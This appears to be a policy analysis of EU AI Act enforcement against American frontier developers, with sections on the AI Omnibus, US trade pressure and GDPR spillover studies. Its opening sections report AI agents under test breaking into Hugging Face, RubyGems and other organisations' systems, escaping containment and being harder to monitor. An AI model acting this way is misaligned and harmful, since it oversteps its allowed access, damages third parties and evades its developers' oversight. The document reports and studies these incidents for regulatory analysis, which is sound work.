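In mid-July, agents that OpenAI was testing entered the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, and that OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were. The agents took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, and the agents stole no customer data, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary.

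On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Google announced a similar case in September, also involving three companies.

OpenAI also confirmed in September that in May its agents had infiltrated RubyGems, a platform for sharing software. RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*. OpenAI said its agents had used the site only to reach the internet, carry out harmless tasks and gather public information.

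In each case the problem began during a developer's own testing or training, before any customer was involved, and a law about products on the market does not obviously cover that stage.

### When Brussels found out

On July 31, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission privately about the incidents before they became public, The Indian Express reported. Benifei gave a different account of the OpenAI case, complaining that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

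Both accounts could be partly true if OpenAI called Brussels after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion but before publishing its own statement on July 21. The officials were better placed than Benifei to know about private conversations, so they are more likely to be right that OpenAI gave notice. But they were speaking two days before their enforcement powers began and had a reason to present the law as working. They also gave no date for the briefings, and a warning a few hours before a blog post would be of little use to a regulator. In public the Commission had seemed inactive, and the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, complained to Soares in July that Europe's response had been "silence".

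A private briefing also differs from the formal incident report that the Act provides for. OpenAI filed such a report about Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), an article for a company that sells AI compliance training. If the Act did not require the report, as Hennis thinks possible, OpenAI did more than the minimum, perhaps because it would soon face a regulator that could fine it.

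OpenAI did not do the same for the RubyGems incident. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in September that the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company, but had received no formal report. Euractiv noted that the Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. OpenAI may have concluded that it had no duty to report this one.

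Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon in November that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and that it had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). One reason was that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. A stricter deadline would not solve that problem, because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion itself, and no reporting duty on OpenAI would have helped it do so.

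### October and November

*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on October 14 that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin’s *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) relayed these details for The Next Web, which had not verified them independently.

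"Investigating" was probably too strong a word, since in November Virkkunen was still describing an investigation as a possible later step. It is also unclear whether the requests Euronews reported were the August ones or a later batch. In speeches that October, Virkkunen listed the same topics as in August: security, outside evaluation and monitoring.

In the next round, on Friday, November 6, the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents, including how many there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were responsible. It also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices in response, and about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The August questions had been about companies' general procedures.

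As of late November, there was no public sign that the Commission had gone beyond requests. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarised that month, the signatories still urged the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. They also warned that the Act's most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them.

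Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had campaigned for active enforcement, predicted in July that the first three to six months would set the tone for years. Nearly four of those months had passed. That is a short time to build a case, and a regulator has to gather information before it can justify stronger action. But companies in California had not yet seen the Commission penalise anyone.

The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the rules had already made companies hand over information, but he declined to give details. American officials could therefore learn little from this work. Virkkunen noted that several US states were conducting their own investigations, so the companies would have faced some questions even without the AI Act.

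### Does the Act cover a model under test?

The AI Act's duties for developers apply to models that a company has placed on the EU market. Article 2(8), as quoted by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before that point. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover a model still being tested, even if it does damage elsewhere.

The Commission rejects that conclusion, but its representatives have described the law differently. It told Soares that developers must assess and mitigate systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run, the main stage of training. The Commission's guidelines for GPAI providers use the same starting point. But an official quoted by Punto Informatico said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, though they would apply if a model left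 the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Regnier said the Commission could enforce the law from the testing phase onwards against a provider whose loss of control affected the internal market.

If the duties begin with pre-training, the AI Office can ask how a developer contains an unreleased model before anything goes wrong. The Office could act only after a model had escaped if the duties begin when it affects the EU market. The prospect of a fine might still make developers more careful, but nobody outside the company would have checked the containment in advance.

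The Act's text does not clearly favour either side. The exemption in Article 2(8) explicitly mentions testing, and it is hard to say that a company has placed a model on the market just because the model broke into a website. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though, and an agent on another company's servers is in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as the temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data, which describes a planned experiment much better than an accident.

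The Commission might also cite the Act's definition of systemic risk, which refers to a significant impact on the EU market. The definition helps explain why lawmakers cared about such models, but it does not specify when the duties start.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus. Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, argued that the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development and leave Europeans unprotected. A court would not have to follow Benifei, but it is awkward for the Commission that Parliament's lead negotiator reads the law more narrowly than it does. (He also told Soares that the AI Office has strong powers over dangerous models already on the EU market.)

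The Commission may not need to win this argument in the Hugging Face case. The Digital SME Alliance pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol was a released product, available in Europe, and that OpenAI already had duties for it. DW reported that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 earlier in July. Because Article 2(8) covers only the period before a model reaches the market, further tests of a released model are hard to fit within it. This reasoning would not apply to an incident involving only unreleased models.

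The Code of Practice offers another route. The Future of Life Institute explained that the Code's test of acceptable risk applies before a developer continues development, as well as before release. A company that relies on the Code to show compliance would weaken its case by skipping that test. Pandit suggested that regulators examine whether signatories such as OpenAI and Anthropic were keeping their commitments, which include reassessing risks after a serious incident.

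Even if the Act applies, the Office may struggle to find a suitable remedy. If a model has not reached the market, the Office cannot withdraw it. Pandit also warned that a provider could say it had shut down the model and was using a different one. He wanted regulators to spell out what they could demand, perhaps including limits on a model's internet access until the developer solves the safety problem. A fine would affect the whole company whichever model it used, but the Commission would first have to establish a breach, which would require winning the argument about testing.

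Victims might look to other EU laws, including those on cybersecurity, data protection and product liability. Gori noted that under the Product Liability Directive, manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will, a defence that seems to fit an escaped agent closely. The EU had also shelved separate AI liability rules that would have made it easier to hold providers accountable.

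### Models that stay outside the European market

The AI Office's position is weaker when a company never offers a model to Europeans. The table gives the most likely answers for American developers, though no court has tested them.

| Situation | Do the Act's duties for models apply? |
|---|---|
| The model is on sale in Europe | Yes, and probably to further tests of it |
| An unreleased model is under test and stays contained | Disputed, and Commission statements differ |
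| An unreleased model escapes and affects the EU market | Yes according to the Commission, no according to some lawyers |
| The developer uses the model only internally, in the US | Probably not, though Europeans' use of its output could change the answer |
| The developer sells the model only in the US | Probably not |
| A US order bars foreigners from using the model | Probably not, unless the model is already on the EU market |

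Internal use matters because a developer can use a model for its own research and software work long before selling it. Apollo Research argued that the Act's testing exemption ends once a company deploys a system, even if only its own employees use it. Apollo also saw a case for applying the Act to a system run abroad if people in the EU, such as the company's European staff, use its output. A separate exemption covers AI built and used solely for scientific research.

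The Act's preamble partly supports both sides. Recital 97 excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Under the same recital, however, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Recitals guide interpretation but do not create duties by themselves. A developer that used a powerful model only inside its San Francisco office would therefore have a good argument that it had no obligations to the AI Office, although the summer's incidents suggest that such a model could still harm outsiders.

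A company that releases a model only in the United States avoids the Act more simply. Apollo's point about output gives the EU a possible basis for applying the Act, but the relevant provision covers AI systems, while Articles 53 and 55 cover the models those systems are built on. As Google did with Bard, the company would probably withhold the model from Europe only until it wanted customers there.

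The US government can also keep a developer out of the European market even if the developer is willing to comply with EU law, as it did with the June 2026 directive that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Under such an order, a developer might even break American law by giving the AI Office's foreign evaluators the access they ask for.

This problem has already occurred. The New Indian Express reported that it took months for the EU to test Anthropic's Mythos following US export control orders. The EU eventually tested the model, but an EU official who spoke anonymously admitted that the obstacle could arise again.

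The directive also suggests that the US government has not entirely given up controlling AI. DW reported that OpenAI had delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and both the directive and the delay show that Washington can influence a release without a general AI safety law. But keeping foreigners from using a model does not make it safer for the Americans who still can. The EU could settle the dispute over testing by amending the AI Act, but it cannot change an American export order. Washington is most likely to issue such an order for the highly capable models that the Act's strictest duties were written to cover.

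## Will the EU keep its own rules?

The argument that the AI Act will keep American developers under oversight assumes that European law stays in place while American policy changes. But the European Commission proposed amending the Act on November 19, 2025, less than 16 months after it entered into force. The resulting law, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed a large part of the Act. It took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the Act's main duties for high-risk systems (AI in sensitive uses) were due to begin. The amendment took about eight months, compared with three years to adopt the original Act.

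### What the AI Omnibus changed

The amendment nearly missed its deadline. Negotiators had expected to agree in late April 2026, but according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, they were still arguing about Annex I, the Act's list of products already covered by EU safety law. Parliament approved the amendment on June 16, and the Council, which represents member states, approved it on June 29. It was signed on July 8 and published on July 24, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

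The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), as adopted, confirms the new dates but does not change when frontier developers' duties for their models apply.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
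| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2, 2026 | Same date, but December 2, 2026 for systems already on sale |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |
| Duties for GPAI models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine GPAI developers | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |

The delay for high-risk systems matters more than the dates suggest. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. The Omnibus explains that selling a single unit before the deadline is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A manufacturer could therefore launch a medical device in July 2028 and go on selling it for years without meeting the new rules. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.)

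Other changes are permanent. The original Act required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but the new version requires them only to take measures that support such understanding. Lawmakers took machinery out of the Act's main rules and told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. They also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI used only for convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger people.

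The new bans make the Act stricter, including for American developers. They cover systems built to produce the prohibited material, and general image generators if users can readily and repeatedly get such images from them and the developer has no adequate safeguards. In January 2026 the Commission had opened an investigation into X over sexualised images made with its Grok tool, Help Net Security reported, but it had to use the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The safeguards suggested in the Omnibus include cleaning training data and teaching a model to refuse, which would also protect Americans, and output filters, which a company could limit to Europe.

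The Omnibus changed one paragraph in the Act's chapter on GPAI models. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice through a formal legal act, though it must still assess whether the code is adequate and publish the result. This makes little difference to developers who signed the existing Code. The extra four months to mark AI-generated content probably helped them more, since most already had chatbots or image generators on sale.

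### Why the frontier duties survived

The official reason for the delay is that Europe was not ready. The technical standards that companies need to show a high-risk system is accurate or secure were late, and so were the national authorities that would check it. The Omnibus states that keeping the original date would have risked a significant increase in costs. Frontier developers had neither problem, because a Code had been available to them since July 2025 and their regulator, the AI Office, already existed.

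This explains the dates well. It also fits the rules on marking AI-generated content. More than 180 organisations had signed a separate code on marking when enforcement began, and lawmakers granted only a short delay for existing products. But it does not explain the permanent cuts, because lawmakers can wait for a late machinery standard without moving machinery to another law.

The cuts look more like relief for European industry. The title of the European Commission's original proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), listed two laws to be amended. The adopted version's title added a third, the machinery regulation, so this change seems to have come out of the negotiations. The dispute that held up the agreement was also about products, which many European companies make. A German machine builder has little reason to lobby against the frontier duties, which fall on a handful of mostly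 American developers.

If European industry's interests explain which rules survived, the frontier duties could become less secure as Europe gains developers of its own. The EU plans seven "AI gigafactories" and is mobilising about €30 billion for them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, spoke to EU leaders when they discussed AI in Dublin in November. Mistral signed the Code, but if it came to see the duties as a handicap, EU leaders would probably be more sympathetic to its objections than to OpenAI's.

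Another, simpler explanation is that the frontier duties had applied since August 2025, so lawmakers would have had to suspend a law already in operation, while the high-risk duties had not yet begun.

Fear of the models explains less of the Omnibus's outcome than one might expect. The Hugging Face intrusion became public about a week after the Omnibus was signed. Worries about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos came earlier and may have strengthened support for the frontier duties late in the negotiations. The summer's incidents came too late to affect the Omnibus, but they could make it harder to weaken those duties later.

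Lack of readiness best explains the delays, and the wish to give industry relief best explains the permanent cuts. Neither explanation implies that European governments are firmly committed to supervising American developers. The duties may have survived mainly because few people in Europe had a reason to remove them.

The EU could also loosen the frontier rules without another Omnibus. The Commission can raise the computing threshold for models with systemic risk through a delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months (which either can extend to six). The developers with the largest models would probably stay above any new threshold, but others could escape the strictest duties. The Commission could accept a weaker Code as adequate, or enforce the current one less. These changes would attract less attention than an amendment to the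 Act.

### Pressure from Washington

The US government has repeatedly attacked EU digital rules, but rarely the AI Act itself. The clearest exception came in the summer of 2025, when the administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code. The related duties under the Act still took effect on schedule that August.

In December 2025 the State Department imposed visa bans on five Europeans, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor users. One was Thierry Breton, who had been an EU commissioner responsible for the AI Act when the Commission proposed it, though the complaint was about the DSA. The Commission opened its Grok investigation under the DSA the following month, so the bans did not end enforcement of that law. They could still make officials and researchers more cautious, which would be hard to detect from outside.

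The economic threats became more serious in 2026. In June Trump threatened a 100% tariff on goods from EU countries planning new digital services taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. These are national taxes on technology companies' revenue and have no connection with the AI Act. On July 21, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that members of Congress had asked Trump to investigate the DSA and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for large platforms, under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. Section 301 lets the US impose tariffs in response to foreign practices it considers unfair.

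Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA. According to Radio Svoboda's *Трамп пригрозил ЕС новыми пошлинами после миллиардного штрафа Google*, €460 million was for favouring Google's own services in search results and €430 million was for stopping app developers on Google Play from directing users to cheaper offers elsewhere. Google had 60 days to comply or face further penalties.

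Trump reacted by announcing an immediate Section 301 investigation into the "robbing" of American companies, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026) and other outlets. He said the fines would be completely reversed and that he expected substantial tariffs as soon as possible, according to TVN24's *Trump ostrzega UE. "Zapłaci bardzo wysoką cenę"*.

Four months later the investigation had apparently not begun. SBS's *트럼프 행정부, 한국·EU·호주 디지털 규제 무역법 301조 조사 검토* cited a Politico report, based on three unnamed sources, that the US Trade Representative was still preparing to investigate the DMA and other digital rules. On November 28 the Townhall opinion column *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026) was still urging Trump to open the investigation formally.

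Washington did propose a tariff of up to 15% on European goods that autumn, but in response to an investigation into excess manufacturing capacity (Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, *U.S. Trade Representative Issues Determination In Structural Excess Capacity Investigations*, 2026). Hearings were set for January 2027.

There is little sign that these threats changed the AI Act or its enforcement. The Omnibus was published on July 24, as Trump was threatening the EU over Google's fine, but lawmakers had settled its text weeks earlier. They left the frontier duties on schedule, though delaying them would have been an obvious first concession to Washington. The AI Office sent its first formal requests in August and questioned OpenAI and Anthropic again in November, while the tariff threat was still pending. By late November, there was also no public sign that the Commission had withdrawn Google's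 fine.

However, the AI Act has not yet been tested as the DMA has. Trump announced his investigation after a large fine on an American company, and the AI Office has not fined anyone. Its first penalty would give Washington a specific AI Act decision to retaliate against. The US ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, said in September that Washington would not let American platforms and companies be regulated so much that they could not outpace China, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială*. His objection applies more to frontier AI than to app stores.

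Where the fines go could add to the dispute. Townhall quoted France's Europe minister, Benjamin Haddad, calling a separate Google antitrust fine "a new revenue stream" that could reduce member states' contributions to the EU budget. Under the Omnibus, fines that the AI Office imposes using its new powers over AI systems also go to the EU budget. This makes it easier to convince people in Washington that regulators fine companies to raise money, though it doesn't mean that they do.

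A trade deal may be a greater danger to the Act than open retaliation. A partisan column in Townhall noted that the EU promised in its 2025 trade agreement with the United States not to introduce network usage fees, which would let telecom companies charge the American services that send large amounts of traffic over their networks. The column complained that European lawmakers were now considering such fees anyway, but the promise shows that digital policy can become part of a trade bargain. The Commission could make a similar concession on AI by promising to restrain its enforcement of the Act without repealing any of it.

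### Whether the AI Office can do the work

The Omnibus left the frontier duties in place and gave the AI Office more to supervise. The Office already oversaw GPAI models and some of the products built on them. Under the new Article 75, it alone supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, even if different subsidiaries made the system and the model. It also supervises AI that forms part of the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise AI in several areas, including regulated products, critical infrastructure and policing.

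For these systems the Office can inspect company premises in the EU, order access to the system, and make a company's promises legally binding. If a company disobeys an order, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or worldwide turnover. It can also recover the cost of its work from companies that broke the rules. These powers should make it harder for an American developer to play national regulators off against each other. But the Office cannot inspect premises in San Francisco, where many of the relevant records and engineers are.

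Estimates of the Office's size vary, partly because they date from different months. A Commission official told Soares in July that it had 145 staff, while a later press report gave a figure of about 125. The official said 34 people worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, so only about half the staff were in the two teams closest to this work. The Commission had also asked for 38 more enforcement posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. AP's "new team of 38" could refer to either the existing safety team or the requested posts, which were not yet funded.

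If the strictest rules cover 5 to 15 companies, as the Code's drafters assumed, 38 safety staff would work out to two to eight people per company. That might be enough to read each company's reports and follow up with questions, but it is a small team for running independent tests on every major model, particularly if developers update their models several times a year. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the Office should concentrate its limited staff on the few providers with the most capable models.

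The Office has sought outside expertise. It appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, The Brussels Times reported. He and the Office's panel of independent experts can help it judge safety reports, but they do not replace permanent staff who follow one company for years.

Lawmakers seem to have recognised the problem. The Omnibus states that the AI Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", and its preamble calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. But the new article applies "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it does not guarantee any money. If the EU refuses the extra posts, it could lose much of its ability to check compliance, even if every duty on frontier developers stays in law.

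### Would other countries hold the line?

If the EU weakened its rules, few other governments could put similar pressure on American developers. Anda Bologa of CEPA found that Peru already had AI laws modelled on the EU's and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting comparable frameworks. But analysts said Peru lacked the means to enforce its laws. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, when its Parliament was prorogued, and Brazil's had passed only one of the country's two legislative chambers when Bologa wrote.

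Britain, Japan, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and Switzerland preferred lighter approaches. Norway was adopting the AI Act itself, so it would be unlikely to hold out if the EU changed course. Bologa pointed to the Act's complexity and the cost of approval before launch. Marco Almada and Anca Radu, two researchers at the University of Luxembourg, thought the EU had moved ahead of international talks on AI, while many governments saw more benefit than risk in the technology.

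South Korea is the most important case outside Europe because it has a general AI law in operation. Its AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024 and in force since January 2026, uses some of the same language about risk and transparency as the EU's AI Act. But according to CEPA, developers of "high-impact" systems only have to file a risk review with the science ministry, and outside certification is optional. Officials can demand corrections once a product is on the market. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about €21,000, while the EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine a frontier developer €15 million or more. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars might comply to protect its reputation or its relations with the Korean government, but the fine alone would give it little reason to.

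South Korea is also under American pressure. In a joint statement with Washington in November 2025, it promised that its digital laws would not discriminate against American companies or create unnecessary barriers for them, as SBS reported. A year later, Washington was preparing a digital investigation that was expected to cover Korean rules too. A smaller economy that depends on access to the American market would find it hard to resist such pressure if the EU had already given way.

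Bologa suggested that a single dramatic AI failure might make other countries look to the EU's law as a template. Several failures occurred in the summer of 2026, but the most visible international response was a proposal for a new international body.

### The push for a global agreement

In September Finland and Norway led an initiative for an international AI safety body. Twenty other countries signed it, and the EU supported it. Trump had dismissed concerns about AI's existential risk as a "hoax". On September 29 Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, acknowledged that the United States had publicly rejected international regulation, according to mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն Թրամփին. Մենք կշարունակենք պնդել գլոբալ արհեստական ինտելեկտի անվտանգության կանոնների վրա* (2026). She said the EU would keep seeking agreements on AI safety and keep applying its own rules in the meantime.

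Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the US midterm elections in November, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres, according to surveys cited in a Financial Times report that Uuk summarised. According to the report, *EU renews push for global AI rules after midterms weaken Trump* (2026), the Commission thought a weaker US president and a public backlash against technology companies might make a deal more likely. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw an opening to talk to Congress about international AI rules but did not expect quick results. Virkkunen said that Brussels was pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

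The think tank ECFR was less hopeful. Its *Friendlier Congress, restless president* noted that Europe had not featured in the campaign and that Democrats lacked the votes to override a presidential veto. Trump also kept extensive powers over tariffs, and a defeat at home might make him more aggressive abroad. But ECFR saw technology as a good subject for talks with the new Congress. It advised Europeans to point out that most DMA complaints come from American companies such as Oracle, to help answer the charge that EU digital law exists to punish American success.

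Congress can hold hearings and pass domestic laws, but it cannot negotiate an international agreement on the president's behalf. A formal treaty would also need the support of two-thirds of the Senate. The new majority can therefore help the EU more by passing legislation or limiting retaliation than by seeking a treaty before Trump leaves office in January 2029.

European governments continued to press for a global agreement on AI safety. EU technology ministers called for one on December 1, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. Hungary had earlier proposed placing external evaluators inside the laboratories that develop advanced models. EU leaders planned to discuss AI again on February 5, 2027. If they want the United States to sign an agreement, they may have to decide whether to offer lighter enforcement of the AI Act in return. Such a deal could place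 American developers under international commitments while weakening the only binding duties they have in Europe for their most powerful models.

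## Data protection: did American users get European rights?

Predictions that the AI Act will protect Americans often rest on what happened with the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), many frontier developers are likely to follow the strictest common standard in US state law wherever their customers are, much as global companies chose to comply with the GDPR worldwide. The commentary gave no evidence for the comparison. Researchers have measured what companies did for people outside Europe after the GDPR took effect on May 25, 2018. A few of the largest companies complied with it worldwide, but most of the American websites studied did not.

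The GDPR lets people see the data a company holds about them, have it corrected or deleted, object to its use and move it to another service. The company needs a legal basis, such as consent, to process the data. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the older European rules, the maximum varied by country, from €12,000 to €600,000 (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022, *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*).

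### Two choices in 2018

In May 2018 Microsoft announced that it would extend the main GDPR rights to its customers worldwide. Facebook instead switched about 1.5 billion non-European users from the terms of its Irish company to those of its American one.

This mattered because of the GDPR's reach, which Peukert and colleagues divided into four cases. The law covers a European company's users wherever they live. It also covers people in Europe who use a foreign company's service, if that company offers them goods or services or monitors their behaviour. It does not cover people outside Europe who use a service based outside Europe. A Facebook user in Australia whose contract was with the Irish company could therefore claim GDPR rights, but lost them when the contract moved to the US company. Americans already had contracts with the US company, so the move did not affect them.

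Yet Facebook also adopted nearly the same privacy policy for everyone that spring, and its announcement promised new protections "No Matter Where You Live". It kept a version of its European privacy practices for users outside Europe but removed its legal duty to follow them there.

Facebook said it would use facial recognition only if people turned the feature on. Users in the EU did have to opt in, but the feature was on by default for many Americans, according to a US government complaint cited in *Cost-Based California Effects* (Frankenreiter, 2022). The complaint was part of the case that Facebook settled with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, for $5 billion in 2019.

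The FTC could act because American law lets it punish companies that break their own published privacy policies. If a company promises a European right in its American policy, the FTC can enforce that promise without a new American statute. This makes the protection more likely to last than a voluntary practice, and a published AI safety framework might create a similar opening. But the FTC must choose to enforce the promise, and a company can usually avoid enforcement by rewriting its policy.

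Airbnb's American privacy policy of April 2018 told users that they could ask the company to erase their personal information. In January 2019, Airbnb changed the wording so that people could request complete deletion only "in certain jurisdictions".

### What American websites promised

Frankenreiter, a legal scholar, collected weekly copies, where available, of the privacy policies of 693 popular websites from November 2017 to October 2019. Of these sites, 357 were run from outside the EU and shown to Americans, and the other 336 served Germany or Britain, then still an EU member. He used software to measure how much the policies changed, then had a sample coded by hand to see what the changes meant.

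The GDPR appears to have led many US sites to expand their privacy policies. Half of the US sites added at least 10% new text between April and July 2018, compared with under 6% in a three-month period the previous winter. However, 37% added nothing, and only 18% rewrote their policies as thoroughly as Google and Facebook, the two companies people usually cite as proof of the Brussels effect.

The new text often gave Americans no new rights. Pinterest's American policy listed rights to see, correct and delete data, but only for users in the European Economic Area ("If you're an EEA user"). Amazon changed the policy on its European sites but not the American one. WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, posted a new policy on its German site in April 2018 but did not change the American version until 2020.

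To deal with policies like Pinterest's, the hand-coding recorded whether each of nine items required by the GDPR, seven of them consumer rights, applied to everyone or only to Europeans. These are the results for October 2018, five months after the law took effect.

| Whose policy, and for whom | Average items met, out of nine | Sites meeting more than half |
|---|---|---|
| European sites, for Europeans | 6.13 | 73 of 96 |
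| US sites, for Europeans | 2.98 | 52 of 150 |
| US sites, for Americans | 1.23 | 10 of 150 |

American users gained a little protection. Between April and October, 44 of the 150 US sites improved it, while ten reduced it. But 58 sites gave Europeans better terms than Americans, and most of the sites that strengthened their policies took steps to limit the new rights to Europeans.

These findings cover what companies promise in their privacy policies. A company could treat people better than its policy requires, but none of the privacy professionals Frankenreiter interviewed thought that a company that had reserved rights for Europeans in writing would grant them to others who asked. A more serious limit is that the method cannot detect changes to a website's design or to how a company stores data, because the policy may never mention them.

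Counting all websites equally also understates the GDPR's effect on American users. Four of the five biggest online services chose to apply the GDPR globally, and an American spends far more time on those than on the average site in the sample. Frontier AI is similarly concentrated in a few companies, so the largest firms' conduct is a better guide to how its developers will behave than the average site's.

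### Why the big companies were different

If companies had adopted a single standard to avoid the cost of separating Americans' data from Europeans', small sites, rather than large ones, should have done so. Separating the data requires systems with a large fixed cost, which a big company can spread over more users. A big company also has more to gain from using Americans' data freely.

Among the 70 US sites that had strengthened their policies, Frankenreiter found the opposite. His model predicted that an online shop with about 22 million monthly visits had about a 24% chance of adopting the same stronger policy for everyone, rising to 40% for a shop with 113 million. The share of visitors from Europe made no clear difference, although in theory a company with more European business has more reason to follow European rules everywhere. Dating and adult sites were far more likely to treat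 everyone alike, with a predicted chance of about 81% for a site with 22 million monthly visits.

Dating sites don't face unusual costs in telling Americans from Europeans, but their customers care strongly about secrecy, so he concluded that demand for privacy probably explained their choice better than cost did. For companies like Google and Facebook, he suggested that users might distrust a powerful company more, or that the companies hoped to persuade American officials that they didn't need a new law.

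Seventy sites may have been too few to reveal a link with European traffic, but the small sample is a less convincing explanation for the finding on size. For the largest companies, the benefit to their reputation may have outweighed the cost of extending the European rule to everyone instead of keeping two versions. That benefit can disappear, and Frankenreiter also warned that further European rules could raise the cost of equal treatment until even these companies decided to separate their users.

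### The same policy for three-quarters of firms

A second study seems to contradict the first. In *Filling the Void*, Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024) compared hand-coded privacy policies from firms' American and European websites and found that 75% of the firms used the same policy for both. According to *Catching Spills*, NYU Law's interview with the two researchers, the sample covered 177 firms in several markets, with policies from before and after the GDPR took effect. The researchers concluded that the law had changed what firms offered American customers.

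The findings disagree less than they first appear to. In Frankenreiter's hand-coded sample, 58 of 150 sites favoured Europeans, so 92, or 61%, did not, which is not far from 75%. The low averages show that many of those 92 gave everyone equally little protection, which is not evidence that European law has spread. A single policy can also contain a clause like Pinterest's. The share of firms with one policy is therefore a poor measure of how many European rights Americans received.

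Marotta-Wurgler and Davis also compared how far US-facing and European policies met the GDPR. They found clear signs of the GDPR's influence, though many policies in both groups fell short of it. An American with the same rights as a European customer may therefore still have fewer than the GDPR requires. Their earlier article, *Contracting for Personal Data* (2019), found that compliance varied from one market to another, which suggests that companies were responding to their customers as well as to the law.

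The two studies differ more sharply on causes. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found that companies were more likely to give Americans the protections that were cheap to provide, as the cost theory predicts. The best predictor was whether a company had a physical presence in the EU. Marotta-Wurgler suggested that European colleagues, and in-house lawyers who talk to one another, persuade the American side of the company to take the GDPR seriously. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis did not find that fear of EU sanctions explained the pattern, although an office in Europe puts a company's staff and assets within a regulator's reach.

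This explanation would support the persistence claim, since the large American AI developers have European offices. It would also mean that compliance depends on people and habits, which may outlast a particular rule. But firms with European offices differ from others in many ways, including how international their customers are, and comparing firms can't fully separate the effects of these differences from the influence of colleagues.

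### Trackers on sites outside the law

Peukert and colleagues studied what websites did rather than their privacy policies, which show only what companies say. When someone opens a web page, the page usually contacts servers run by other companies, which supply advertisements, count visitors or deliver videos. Those companies can see the visitor's internet address and may send back a cookie, a small file that lets them recognise the device later. The researchers recorded these contacts on 110,706 websites about twice a month, for a year before the GDPR and six months after it.

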